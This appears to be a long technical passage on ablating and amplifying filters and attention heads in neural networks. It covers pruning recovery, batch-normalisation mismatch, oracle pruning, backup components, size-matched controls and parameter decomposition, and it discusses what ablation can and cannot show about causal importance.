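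The separation between classes is partly due to the easy dataset. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, where the same kind of network reached about 80 per cent accuracy, related classes such as baby, boy and girl shared features. Suppressing the main feature for aquarium fish still lowered accuracy on that class, but strong suppression reduced accuracy on other classes more than it did in the ten-class network.

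### Switching filters on in an image generator

When a network generates images, an experimenter can see what amplifying a filter adds to the picture. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to create realistic pictures, in *GAN Dissection*. They found filters that were active in the same parts of a generated picture as objects such as trees or doors, then switched those filters off and on to see how the picture changed.

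In their later paper on classifiers and generators, Bau and colleagues switched off more and more of the tree filters in a GAN trained on scenes with churches. The trees in its pictures became fewer and smaller, while other objects, such as buildings, stayed the same.

Switching filters on is different from amplifying them. To add doors, the experimenters set 20 filters to a fixed high value at a single position in the layer, regardless of their previous output. This can insert a door where the filters' original output was zero, which amplifying them could not do. According to *On the Units of GANs*, a 2019 summary of the work, the same 20 values produce doors whose size, alignment and colour suit their location.

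Bau and colleagues found it nearly impossible to add a door in a tree or in the sky. Later layers combine the door signal with the maps that represent the surroundings, and where those maps represent sky, no door results. Forcing the filters on therefore produces a door only where the surroundings suit one.

The effects are reliable enough to use in a drawing program. In the demonstration on the *GAN Dissection* project page, each button, such as "door" or "brick", controls a set of 20 filters. When a user paints with a button, the program switches those filters on or off in the painted area, and the network redraws the picture to fit.

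## Changes in later layers and recovery through retraining

Ablating a filter leaves the weights in later layers unchanged but alters their inputs. Each sum in the next layer loses the contribution from that filter's feature map. If 64 maps contribute independently and equally, removing one typically changes the sum by √(1/64), or an eighth, of its standard deviation. Removing half of them changes it by √(1/2), or about 71 per cent.

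Such an error can shrink before it reaches the output, because a ReLU outputs zero for any sum that stays negative, and other filters may carry the same information. The error can also grow if later layers respond strongly to small differences. If each layer multiplied the relative error by 0.8, an error of 12.5 per cent would shrink to about 1 per cent after ten layers. With a factor of 1.2, it would grow to 77 per cent. The effect of amplifying filters can fade in the same way, as Lindsay and Miller found in the early layers of VGG-16.

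### Normalisation statistics that no longer fit

Batch normalisation adds a further error, because its stored mean and variance describe the intact network. For example, a filter in the next layer might compute sums with a mean of 4 and a variance of 4, to which the silenced map contributed a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, independently of the rest. Without that map, the sums have a mean of 3 and a variance of 3. The normalisation step still subtracts 4 and divides by 2, so its output has a mean of −0.5 instead of 0. If γ is 1, β is 0 and the sums follow a normal distribution, the filter's ReLU is now active at 28 per cent of positions instead of 50 per cent, even though the filter itself was not altered.

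Recomputing the mean and variance on the damaged network brings the figure back to 50 per cent but does not restore the missing information. In this example, the new sums correlate with the old ones at √(3/4), or about 0.87, both before and after the recomputation.

Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, argue that this mismatch explains most of the accuracy that networks lose when engineers delete many of their weights at once. If a filter's inputs vary independently, the variance of its output is

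variance = Σ w² · (variance of the input that w multiplies)

Deleting weights removes terms from this sum, but the normalisation step still divides by the old, larger spread. The next layer then receives a weaker signal and weakens it further. If each layer keeps 90 per cent of the variance it receives, only 0.9²⁵, or 7 per cent, is left after 25 layers. The last layers then give nearly the same output for every image. However, this assumes that the maps vary independently. If two maps rise and fall together and the next layer subtracts one from the other, removing either raises the variance.

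Saikumar and Varghese deleted the smallest 80 per cent of the weights in a 152-layer residual network, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell below 1 per cent. They raised it to 68.2 per cent by restoring the variance of the network's activations, without changing any trainable weight. The drop in accuracy straight after an ablation can therefore greatly overstate how much information the network has lost. But because they deleted only the smallest weights, the result doesn't show that a network could recover as easily from losing its most important filters.

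Li, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *EagleEye*, found the same problem after removing whole filters. They pruned MobileNet V1, a compact ImageNet classifier, in 50 ways. Each time, they chose at random how many filters to remove from each layer, then removed those with the smallest L1 norms. Accuracy before retraining was very low in every case and correlated poorly with accuracy after retraining. They then froze the weights and recomputed the normalisation statistics on a thirtieth of the training images, which took about ten seconds. Accuracy after this step correlated more strongly with accuracy after retraining, by all three correlation measures they tried.

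Damage is also uneven within a layer. *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation* (2026) describes pruned networks in which some channels have almost no variance left while their neighbours remain active. The proposed repair gives each channel its own gain before recomputing the statistics:

gain = √(intact variance / damaged variance)

A channel whose variance has fallen from 4 to 1 gets a gain of 2. If the variance has fallen to 0.0001, the formula gives a gain of 200, which could mostly amplify noise, so the method pulls unreliable gains back towards 1. A single gain for the whole layer would do worse. If two channels each had a variance of 4 and one has fallen to 0, the combined gain is √(8/4), or 1.41, which makes the unchanged channel too strong and leaves the other at 0. Fully recomputing the statistics afterwards would cancel these gains, apart from the effect of the small constant ε, so they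 should matter most in channels whose variance has fallen close to ε. *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability* (2026) uses the same repair and notes that it needs neither labels nor gradients.

### Comparing a layer before and after damage

Researchers often want to know whether a damaged network still organises images as it did before. One method starts with the list of activations that each image produces in a layer. For every pair of images, the researcher calculates 1 minus the correlation between their two lists. The results form a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix, in which two photographs of cats would normally have a low value and a cat and a lorry a high one. To compare the matrices of the intact and damaged networks, researchers use Kendall's rank correlation:

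τ = (C − D) / (½ n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of entries in each matrix, C is the number of pairs of entries that are in the same order in both matrices, and D is the number in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so when τ is 0.5, 75 per cent of pairs are in the same order.

Another method, the neighbourhood hit, measures how well a layer separates the classes. It is the share of each image's nearest neighbours in the layer that belong to the same class as the image. Researchers also draw two-dimensional maps with methods such as UMAP, which places images with similar activations close together. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two distorts some distances, so a class may look split on the map even though the network can still separate it easily from the others.

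All these methods describe how images lie relative to each other, whereas the next layer applies fixed weights and thresholds to the values themselves. Suppose a layer outputs values from 1 to 2 for dogs and from 4 to 5 for cats, and the output layer classifies anything above 3 as a cat. If an ablation subtracts 3 from every value, dogs fall between −2 and −1 and cats between 1 and 2. Every image keeps the same neighbours, so the neighbourhood hit is still perfect, but the network now classifies every cat as a dog.

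### Separable classes and wrong answers

Something like this may have happened in an experiment by Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*. They trained small networks, each with three convolutional layers of 64 filters, on three sets of images: handwritten digits, old Japanese characters and clothing. Ablating up to 40 per cent of a layer's filters made little difference to accuracy, so they concentrated on removing a random half.

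In the network for Japanese characters, ablating half of the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points on one class but by only 0.4 on another. The neighbourhood hit, calculated from UMAP maps with six neighbours per image, hardly changed in the later hidden layers. The misclassified images stopped forming separate clusters only in the output layer. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the ablation distorted the representation of the worst-affected class and that this distortion grew from layer to layer.

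A shift like the one in the dog and cat example would also fit, since it doesn't require the distortion to grow. The overall neighbourhood hit is a coarse measure here too. The worst-affected class makes up a tenth of the test images, so its loss of 30.9 points involves about 3 per cent of all test images. Even if all of those images had moved among other classes, the average would have fallen by only a few points. Training a new output layer on the damaged network's activations would test the explanation more directly, because the new layer could correct a shift but not a loss of information.

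The class that lost 0.4 points showed the opposite pattern. Its images formed a single cluster in the intact network but not after the ablation. The network still classified nearly all of them correctly, so a visible change on the map can have almost no effect on accuracy.

Meyes and colleagues could not explain why some classes lost more accuracy than others. In the digit network, sevens lost the most accuracy and threes the least, averaged over 100 random ablations, although both digits were about equally well separated in a map of the original images. Classes that the intact network classified less accurately also tended to lose more accuracy, with correlations of 0.60, 0.48 and 0.26 in the three networks. None of these correlations was statistically significant, with only ten classes in each network.

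### Simulating brain disease

Some medical researchers damage convolutional networks to model brain injury and dementia. They usually delete random weights to represent lost connections between neurons, so their results are only indirect evidence about removing filters. In an early example, *Modeling cognitive deficits following neurodegenerative diseases and traumatic brain injuries* (2016), Lusch, Weholt and colleagues found that the same amount of damage could have very different effects depending on which connections it hit.

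In *Modeling Neurodegeneration in silico With Deep Learning*, Tuladhar, Moore and colleagues (2021) modelled posterior cortical atrophy, a form of Alzheimer's disease that affects vision. They trained 25 copies of VGG-19 to sort photographs into 100 classes, with an average accuracy of 76.48 per cent, then deleted weights throughout each network in steps of 0.1 per cent. Accuracy had measurably fallen by the time 0.2 per cent of the weights were deleted, and had reached chance by 30 per cent. Even then, the dissimilarity matrices of the last hidden layer resembled those of the intact networks more than random noise would.

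As weights were removed, the networks retained broad categories longer than specific ones. The 100 classes belong to 20 larger groups, such as flowers and insects, which were not used as labels in training. In the intact networks, 39 per cent of errors stayed within the right group, for example when a network mistook a rose for a tulip. That share held steady until 1.3 per cent of the weights had been removed, after which the errors became more random. The matrices also preserved the structure of the groups better than that of single classes.

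These networks were not retrained. Moore, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of neuroplasticity in a CNN-based in-silico model of neurodegeneration*, therefore added retraining. They trained VGG-19 with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 and deleted a random fifth of its weights. They then retrained the rest for three epochs, keeping the deleted weights at zero. The table compares the network at each stage. The Brain-Score in the last column measures how well the network's activations predict recordings from macaque visual cortex.

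| Stage | Accuracy | Similarity to intact network (τ) | Brain-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 93.7% | 1 | 0.342 |
| A fifth of weights deleted | 10.0% | 0.25 | 0.335 |
| After retraining | 92.4% | 0.78 | 0.341 |

The Brain-Score hardly changed even though the damaged network did no better than chance. Calculating the score involves fitting a new regression from the network's activations to the recordings. This regression can compensate for changes in scale, which the network's own output layer cannot do.

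After retraining, τ recovered to 0.78, which means that the retrained and intact networks agreed on the order of about 89 per cent of pairs, compared with 63 per cent before retraining. But any good classifier is likely to represent cats as more similar to dogs than to lorries. Without knowing how closely two separately trained networks agree, we can't tell whether retraining restored the original representation or built another suited to the same task.

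Some of the recovery may not have required relearning. Deleting a random fifth of the weights lowers the variance of each layer's sums by about a fifth, if the inputs are independent. By Saikumar and Varghese's reasoning, this reduction compounds across layers, so about 3 per cent of the variance (0.8¹⁶) would remain after 16 convolutional layers. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that retraining recalculates the normalisation statistics as a side effect. Recomputing only those statistics would have shown how much accuracy returned without changing the weights.

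Moore and colleagues repeated the cycle 15 times, deleting a fifth of the remaining weights each time. With 96.5 per cent of the weights gone, retraining still restored accuracy to 77.6 per cent. They also tested a compressed network, made by removing filters with small L1 norms until 8.54 per cent of the weights remained. After losing 59 per cent of its remaining weights, the compressed network had 0.70 million left and recovered to 88.1 per cent accuracy. The larger network reached only 77.6 per cent with about the same number, so the number of surviving weights does not by itself determine recovery. The larger network had been through more rounds of damage, and its surviving weights were spread thinly across many filters.

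### Retraining after random removal

If retraining can make up for so much damage, the choice of filters to remove may not matter much. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, using a VGG-16 with 69 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. They removed the same share of filters from every layer, working from the last layer to the first and retraining briefly after each. They then retrained the whole network for 12 epochs on a tenth of the training images. The final column of the table shows the results of retraining on all the images.

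| How they chose the filters | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 50% removed, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L1 norm | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% | 67.6% |
| At random | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% | 67.0% |
| Largest share of zeros | 64.7% | 56.4% | 42.2% | 67.1% |
| Smallest gradient | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% | 66.6% |

Only the L1 norm beat random removal at every level, and by no more than 2.4 points. In ResNet-50, however, random removal beat the L1 norm by 0.4 to 0.8 points. Removing a random half of each layer's filters almost certainly removes some of the network's most important ones, since the chance that the top ten in a large layer all survive is about 1 in 1,000. The networks must therefore have recovered from losing filters they had relied on.

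Choosing filters by their importance to particular classes did no better than removing them at random. Mittal and colleagues pruned the network for use on only 52 of the 1,000 classes. One method kept the filters with the largest gradients on images of those classes. With three quarters of the filters removed, this method reached 65.5 per cent accuracy after retraining, compared with 69.2 per cent for random removal and 72.9 per cent for the L1 norm.

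Papers use "random pruning" for different procedures, so results like these are easy to misquote. In *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, Li, Adamczewski and colleagues (2022) randomly chose how many filters to remove from each layer, but used an importance score to decide which ones. They compared six scores this way and found no clear winner after retraining. Their results show that elaborate scores have little advantage over simple norms, but don't show that a network recovers equally well whichever filters it loses.

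### Does the oracle predict recovery?

In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, first posted in December 2024 and since revised, Feng, Tao and Wang asked whether the damage caused by removing filters predicts how well the network performs after retraining. They trained about 37,000 models. For the larger convolutional networks, they repeatedly removed a random half of the filters from most or all layers, measured the loss on the training images, retrained the network and measured its test accuracy. If the networks with the least initial damage also recovered best, the correlation between this loss and final accuracy should be clearly negative.

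The Kendall correlations were 0.02 for ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for VGG19 on CIFAR-100 and 0.19 for ResNet18 on ImageNet. The first two are indistinguishable from zero. A τ of 0.19 means that about 60 per cent of pairs are in the same order in both rankings. Taken as printed, the positive sign would mean that networks with more initial damage tended to end up slightly more accurate.

The link was much stronger in a toy network with ten filters per layer, trained on handwritten digits. When Feng and colleagues removed two filters from a single layer, the correlation was between −0.60 and −0.76, depending on the layer. When they removed half the layer, it was between −0.51 and −0.60. Removing half the filters in all three convolutional layers weakened it to −0.14. It also weakened when they used harder images or made the network deeper or wider.

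They also took the choice with the lowest loss after pruning, as a stand-in for the oracle's choice, and measured what share of random choices beat it after retraining. The share was 71.2 per cent for VGG19, 25.3 per cent for ResNet56 and 36.88 per cent for ResNet18. These figures are weaker evidence than the correlations because each depends on how well a single pruned network recovered. If initial damage were unrelated to recovery, that network could finish anywhere in the ranking, and any share from 0 to 100 per cent would be equally likely.

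The study's design also made a strong correlation unlikely in the larger networks. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose half of 64 filters, so even a thousand random choices will almost never include one that removes only the least important filters. Most will do similar, severe damage. For example, ten pruned versions of an image transformer had losses between 6.98 and 7.07, slightly worse than the loss of 6.91 (ln 1,000) from guessing among 1,000 classes with equal probability. All ten had stopped working, so small differences in their losses could hardly show which had kept the most useful parts. After retraining, they reached accuracies between 74.1 and 76.3 per cent.

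Outdated normalisation statistics could also have hidden a link, as they did in *EagleEye*. But the candidates in *EagleEye* differed in how many filters each layer lost, which is probably easier to relate to final accuracy than which filters were removed. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy after 10 per cent of the retraining schedule was a better predictor, and it correlated strongly with accuracy at the end.

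They limit their conclusion to pruning followed by retraining. When the network is not retrained, as is common with large language models, methods derived from the oracle still do better than removing the smallest weights.

### Filters in use and filters needed

The oracle score measures how much a trained network uses a filter. Accuracy after retraining concerns a separate question, whether a network of the same design could do the task without it. If L is the training loss and w stands for the trained weights, the two quantities are

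use = L(w without the filter) − L(w)

need = lowest possible L without the filter − lowest possible L with it

If training reaches the lowest possible loss, need is never greater than use, because the best weights without the filter do at least as well as the original weights with the filter removed. Need is also never negative, because the full network could set the extra filter to zero. A filter can have high use but zero need, for example when a network relies on one filter to detect snow but could learn to detect it with another.

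In a plain convolutional network, need is the same for every filter in a layer, because swapping two filters, along with the weights that receive their maps, leaves the network's function unchanged. The formula measures how much worse the network does with one fewer filter in that layer. With perfect retraining, the result would depend only on how many filters were removed from each layer, so no ranking within a layer could predict it. A weak correlation after retraining is therefore not evidence that a score fails to identify the filters a trained network uses.

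In practice, retraining starts from the surviving weights and may stop well short of the lowest possible loss. It can even fail completely, as in the residual networks that stayed at chance after Chen and colleagues removed their largest weights. The choice of which filters to remove can then still matter, but it should matter less as retraining becomes more thorough. Mittal and colleagues' results for VGG-16 fit this expectation. When they removed half the filters, choosing them by L1 norm beat choosing them at random by 2.4 points after retraining on a tenth of the images, and by 0.6 points after retraining on all of them.

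## Whether a high score marks a causally necessary filter

A claim that a filter is necessary means little unless it specifies the behaviour, the test images, the replacement value and whether the network may retrain. A complete claim might be that setting the filter's map to zero after the ReLU, without retraining, lowers accuracy on ski resorts by at least 5 points more than doing the same to a comparable filter in the same layer. Changing any of these terms can change whether the filter counts as necessary. The waterfall filter in AlexNet mattered a great deal for waterfalls but hardly affected overall accuracy, and Feng and colleagues found that damage before retraining predicts little about accuracy afterwards.

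### Necessity and sufficiency

Under the working definitions in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), a set of components is necessary if performance falls when the experimenter ablates it and leaves everything else intact. The set is sufficient if the model performs as well as before when the experimenter ablates everything else. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, tests sufficiency by zeroing every component outside the proposed set. Bau and colleagues did the same within one layer when they kept only 20 of its 512 filters.

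"Sufficient" can also mean, more loosely, that strongly amplifying a few filters is enough to produce an answer. The filters that Chouman and colleagues amplified were often sufficient in this sense but not necessary, since the network still recognised most images of a class without them.

A filter can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. If a later filter fires only when filters A and B are both active, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. If it fires when either A or B is active, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that disabling parts of an intact network one at a time reveals both inputs in the first case but neither in the second. Restoring parts one at a time in a disabled network does the reverse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes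 the same limitation in a toy transformer.

### Where scores and damage disagree

An importance score can be wrong in either direction.

| | Removal does a lot of damage | Removal does little damage |
|---|---|---|
| High score | The network uses the filter, as predicted | Other filters carry the same information, later layers ignore the output, or the test cannot register the damage |
| Low score | The score misses what the filter does, or the replacement value itself does harm | The filter is dispensable under these conditions, though it may be a backup |

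Redundancy is the best-known reason why ablating a high-scoring filter can do little damage, as with the two identical dog filters described earlier. A filter can also have high selectivity when later layers don't use its output, because selectivity measures only how the filter responds.

If a filter has a low score but ablating it does a lot of damage, the filter may respond to something rare, or its output may be informative only in combination with another filter's. But sometimes the low score is right and the damage comes from the replacement value, as when an experimenter zeroes a filter whose output is always about 5.

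Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, measured the first kind of mismatch in ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, all trained on CIFAR-100. They separate how much a filter's output is related to the task from how well other filters in the layer could supply it. For the task, they correlate the filter's average output with the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. They then convert the correlation ρ into an amount of information:

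task information = −½ log(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.14, and one of 0.9 gives 0.83. The same formula gives the overlap between two filters, with ρ as the correlation between their outputs.

They also measured how much of the variation in its input each filter passes on. In untrained networks, this quantity and task information ranked the filters in a layer similarly, with correlations of about 0.7 in ResNet-18 and VGG-16. In the trained networks, the average correlation across layers was 0.01, so a filter with a strong, varied output is not especially likely to carry much information about the class.

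Safaai and colleagues ablated 2,720 filters one at a time without retraining. Where the loss rose by more than 0.001, they estimated the missing filter's map from eight other filters in the layer and substituted the estimate. This helped in 84.3 per cent of cases and typically undid about two thirds of the damage. So the layer often still contained most of the lost information, but the next layer's weights were not set up to extract it from the remaining filters. This helps explain why networks can recover so well with retraining.

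The scores predicted damage poorly. For single ablations, the best reported combination of scores, which favours removing filters with weak input variation and good substitutes, had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with low damage. When many filters were pruned, scores based on input variation and overlap did better than scores based on task information in all three networks, but in VGG-16 the size of the weights did better than both.

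### Units that a linear probe picks out

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the outputs of some units to find out whether the class can be predicted from them. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network depends on the units that make a probe accurate. They used AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, all trained on ImageNet.

For each class and layer, the researchers measured every unit's average output on images of the class and on other images. A unit's selectivity is the difference between these averages, and its magnitude is its overall level of activity. They divided the units into four equal groups by selectivity, then divided each group into four by magnitude, giving 16 equal cells. They trained a probe on each cell's units and, separately, set those units to zero. They measured the damage from zeroing as the number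 of places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of 1,000 classes. If "bookcase" drops from first to fourth, for example, the damage is 3.

Probes were most accurate on units at both extremes of selectivity. Units that respond less to bookcases than to other things can also be used to tell whether a picture shows a bookcase, but deleting them did not affect the network's ability to identify the class. In all four networks, deleting the group of units that were most selective for the class and most active did the most damage, although AlexNet was tested on 50 classes and the other three on only 8. Deleting this group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of classes. For the junco, a small bird, the drop was at most 60 places in every layer.

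Zeroing a very active unit changes the next layer's input more than zeroing a quiet one, which may account for some of the damage. The size of the change alone can't explain the results in AlexNet and VGG-16, where zeroing very active but unselective units did much less damage. It may explain more in MobileNetV2, where highly active cells mattered at all levels of selectivity. Hayne and colleagues had no control that matched the size of the change.

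The study also suggests why selectivity alone predicts damage so weakly. The most selective quarter of a layer's filters includes one group whose ablation does a great deal of damage and three whose ablation does much less, and a ranking by selectivity averages over all four.

### Backup components

Some filters affect the output only when another filter is removed. Suppose filter A outputs 5 for dogs, and filter B in a later layer receives 5 from other filters and subtracts A's output, so B outputs ReLU(5 − 5) = 0. If the dog score is the sum of A and B, it is 5. Removing A raises B's output to 5, so the score stays at 5. Removing only B also leaves the score at 5, but removing both lowers it to 0. With both filters intact, B outputs 0 on these images, so its Taylor score is 0, the same as that of a filter that does nothing.

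*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) proves that no score computed for single units in the intact model can reliably distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant unit. Its main example is a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Three attention heads contribute most to this, but ablating all three lowers the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' separate effects would suggest.

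To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect twice:

growth = effect of removing the head once the main set is gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

If the effect is a drop in accuracy and the main set is a single filter, this growth equals the two-filter interaction defined earlier. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by this growth placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. Ranking by ordinary single ablation did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths reduced the 94 per cent figure to 40 per cent. The growth therefore depends on which heads are missing and isn't a general effect of damage.

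Damaged models can compensate for a lost part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer increases the effect of another, even in a model trained without dropout. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of this compensation is already present before the damage. They weakened the main signal in steps in four language models that judge statements true or false, and measured the contribution of later units. For 68 of 81 directions, the contribution changed along a reliable slope as the signal weakened, and 52 of these opposed the signal. On this account, deleting the main unit removes what the other units were already opposing, so no dormant part has to switch on.

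An experimenter can distinguish the two accounts by lowering the gain gradually. The response would show a threshold if the backup acts as a switch, and a straight line if it acts as a counterweight. In either case, the ranking can be corrected by removing the top-ranked filters and scoring the others again. The backups in these studies are parts of transformers, and how often convolutional filters play the same role is still unknown.

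### Damage from the size of the change

Ablating a filter can harm a network because it removes what the filter computed, or because any change of that size at that point would do harm. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push a network's activations outside their natural range. Repeating the ablation with zeros, means and values from other images as replacements helps tell the two explanations apart, but all three may disturb a sensitive layer.

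Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, designed a control for this. MambaVision is an image classifier with convolutional early stages, followed by attention blocks and blocks of another type called Mamba. Replacing a block's output with its mean is the same as adding a change to each channel. The control adds the same changes to the wrong channels. If the real ablation changes three channels by −3, 0 and 1, the control might change them by 1, −3 and 0. The total size is identical, but the change no longer corresponds to what the block computed. The quantity of interest is

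content effect = accuracy under the control − accuracy under the real ablation

The first attention block of the third stage seemed to be the most important block in the smallest MambaVision. Ablating it lowered accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet photographs by 1.13 points, but the control lowered it by 1.29. Across all 12 blocks, the content effect (the damage from the real ablation minus the damage from its control) averaged −0.016 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The ranking of blocks by damage mostly reflected how sensitive the network was at each position. In DeiT-Small, a plain image transformer, the real ablation of one layer did 4.2 points more damage than its control, so the test can detect content effects when they exist.

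Ablating all six attention blocks together caused a drop of 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for the closest control, so the blocks' content did matter as a group. The single ablations had not shown this. Kousar and Zia also caution that MambaVision's content effects are small partly because its total damage is small. Relative to that damage, the effects are about as large as in Swin-T, another image transformer.

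The equivalent control for a group of filters is to apply each filter's change to a different map in the layer. This may create negative values after a ReLU, which would not normally occur there, so it is simpler to compare the chosen filters with others whose removal changes the layer's output by a similar amount. Flipping the sign of the change, which Kousar and Zia also tried, is not useful for a single filter. Zero ablation subtracts the filter's map, so flipping the sign doubles the map instead. According to the loss expansion in α, removing and doubling a filter should do roughly equal harm in a trained network, even when the filter is important.

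### An audit of attention-head ablation

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested how three choices affect the conclusions drawn from ablating the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Huang's conditions for a causal claim are a verified implementation, a metric that is not already at its floor or ceiling, and matched controls on data that was not used to choose the heads.

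Huang first corrected an existing program for ablating attention heads. The program zeroed a slice of the attention block's output after the block had mixed the heads together, so the slice contained a bit of every head. Huang's version zeroed each head before the mixing. The effects measured by the two versions were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

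A convolution doesn't mix its feature maps after computing them, so this error doesn't arise with filters. The comparable mistakes with filters, described earlier, come from overlooking batch normalisation or skip connections. The tests Huang used are still applicable. They check that the intervention zeroes all the intended values and changes no others, and that undoing it restores the original output exactly.

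Damage may not show up in accuracy when the score is close to 0 or 100 per cent. GPT-2 small got 0 per cent on a set of additions, so no ablation could lower its score. It got 99.5 per cent on a task that required copying a word from earlier in the text, where ablating a head could make the model much less confident without changing an answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which changes in both situations. Accuracy can also miss the effects of ablating filters, particularly in experiments that start only with correctly classified images.

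Log-probability also has a weakness, because it changes when a network becomes more or less confident, even if the order of the classes stays the same. In the smallest MambaVision, ablating the last attention block did more damage than the control when measured by accuracy, but less when measured by log-probability. Kousar and Zia use the rank of the correct class as a third measure because it doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by a positive number.

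Separate data are needed because choosing the filters with the largest measured effects exaggerates those effects. Suppose none of a layer's 512 filters matters, and each measured drop in accuracy is noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The ten largest drops will still average about 1.2 points, but the same ten filters will average about 0 on new images. Huang chose the top five heads on 100 copying examples and tested them on 100 others. Removing one of these heads had an average effect of 0.412 natural log units. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five and 0.051 for sets drawn from the same layers, and no control set reached 0.412.

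The largest of 365 class drops looks large even by chance. Separate data solve this problem too, because an experimenter can identify the worst-affected class on one half of the images and measure its drop on the other.

Huang's controls took little compute because they reused the effects of removing heads singly. They therefore do not show what happens when all five heads are removed at once, which often matters more when filters are redundant. The audit also did not establish that the heads were specific to copying. Their advantage on copying over addition was only weakly distinguishable from that of random heads (p = 0.078), and less so when Huang repeated the test with 500 examples (p = 0.274).

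Ranking on one set of images and testing on another works for convolutional channels too. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranks channels by their link to a marked region in one picture of a Birman cat, then tests the effect of removing them on other pictures. The network's confidence fell faster when the top-ranked channels were removed first than when the order was random, at least once a moderate share had been removed.

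### Parts that can be removed by any amount

A single filter may also be the wrong thing to test. Removing a filter that responds to both wheels and faces affects both. If six filters jointly represent wheels, removing one may affect nothing. Leavitt and Morcos proposed testing directions that combine several filters. A newer approach learns which parts to test from the network's weights.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part detects one pattern in its input and writes the result to the outputs in fixed proportions. For a given input, every part has a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which limits how far an experimenter may weaken it:

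m = g + (1 − g)r, for any r from 0 to 1

Here m multiplies the part, as a gain multiplies a filter. If g is 1, m must stay at 1, and if g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1. The values of g are valid only if the network's output stays approximately the same for every permitted combination of m values across the parts. A part is therefore unimportant if it can be removed completely, partly or not at all without changing the output much, whatever is done to the other unimportant parts.

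This is stricter than an ordinary ablation, which tests only m = 0. Suppose a filter outputs 4, one later filter passes this value on, and another subtracts twice the amount by which it exceeds 2. If the first filter's output is multiplied by α, the total is 4α − 2 · ReLU(4α − 2). The total is 0 whether the filter is intact or removed, so an ordinary ablation would count the filter as irrelevant, but the total rises to 2 when α is ½.

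The definition also handles redundancy better. In the earlier example, two identical dog filters each add 3 to the dog score, against a cat score of 2. If we require only that the answer remain "dog", then 3m_A + 3m_B must exceed 2 even when both filters are as weak as permitted, so g_A + g_B must exceed ⅔. The filters therefore can't both have an importance of 0, even though removing either one alone doesn't change the answer.

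Two parts that cancel each other also count as important. In an example from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), removing both parts leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it. A test that removed all supposedly unimportant parts together would miss the importance of both.

Nobody can check every combination of values, so the 2025 method draws random ones during training and penalises changes in the output and high values of g. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. The 2026 version also searches for the combinations that do the most harm. In a small language model with 67 million parameters, it found about 10,000 parts in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at any one position in the text. The guarantee was only approximate. The output diverged from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure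 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, and by 25.3 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

Both studies decomposed other kinds of network, but the idea would extend naturally to a convolutional layer, whose weights form a matrix with one row per filter. A part could then detect a single pattern and write it to several feature maps, so the important unit need not correspond to any single filter. A much simpler test, which does not require learning new parts, is to give all the low-ranked filters random gains between 0 and 1 and see whether the output changes.

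### How far to trust ablation

The argument for ablation is that it tests the network more directly than any other method. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls it the strongest available method for establishing causal relationships in neural networks, on the grounds that if performance falls when a component is removed, that component must have been contributing. Selectivity and probe accuracy can't support that inference, as shown by the units that Hayne and colleagues deleted without effect.

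However, this inference is not justified if "contributing" means supplying information. In MambaVision, the controls did as much damage as the real ablations without removing what the blocks had computed. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that inserting activations can also mislead, by changing an answer through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

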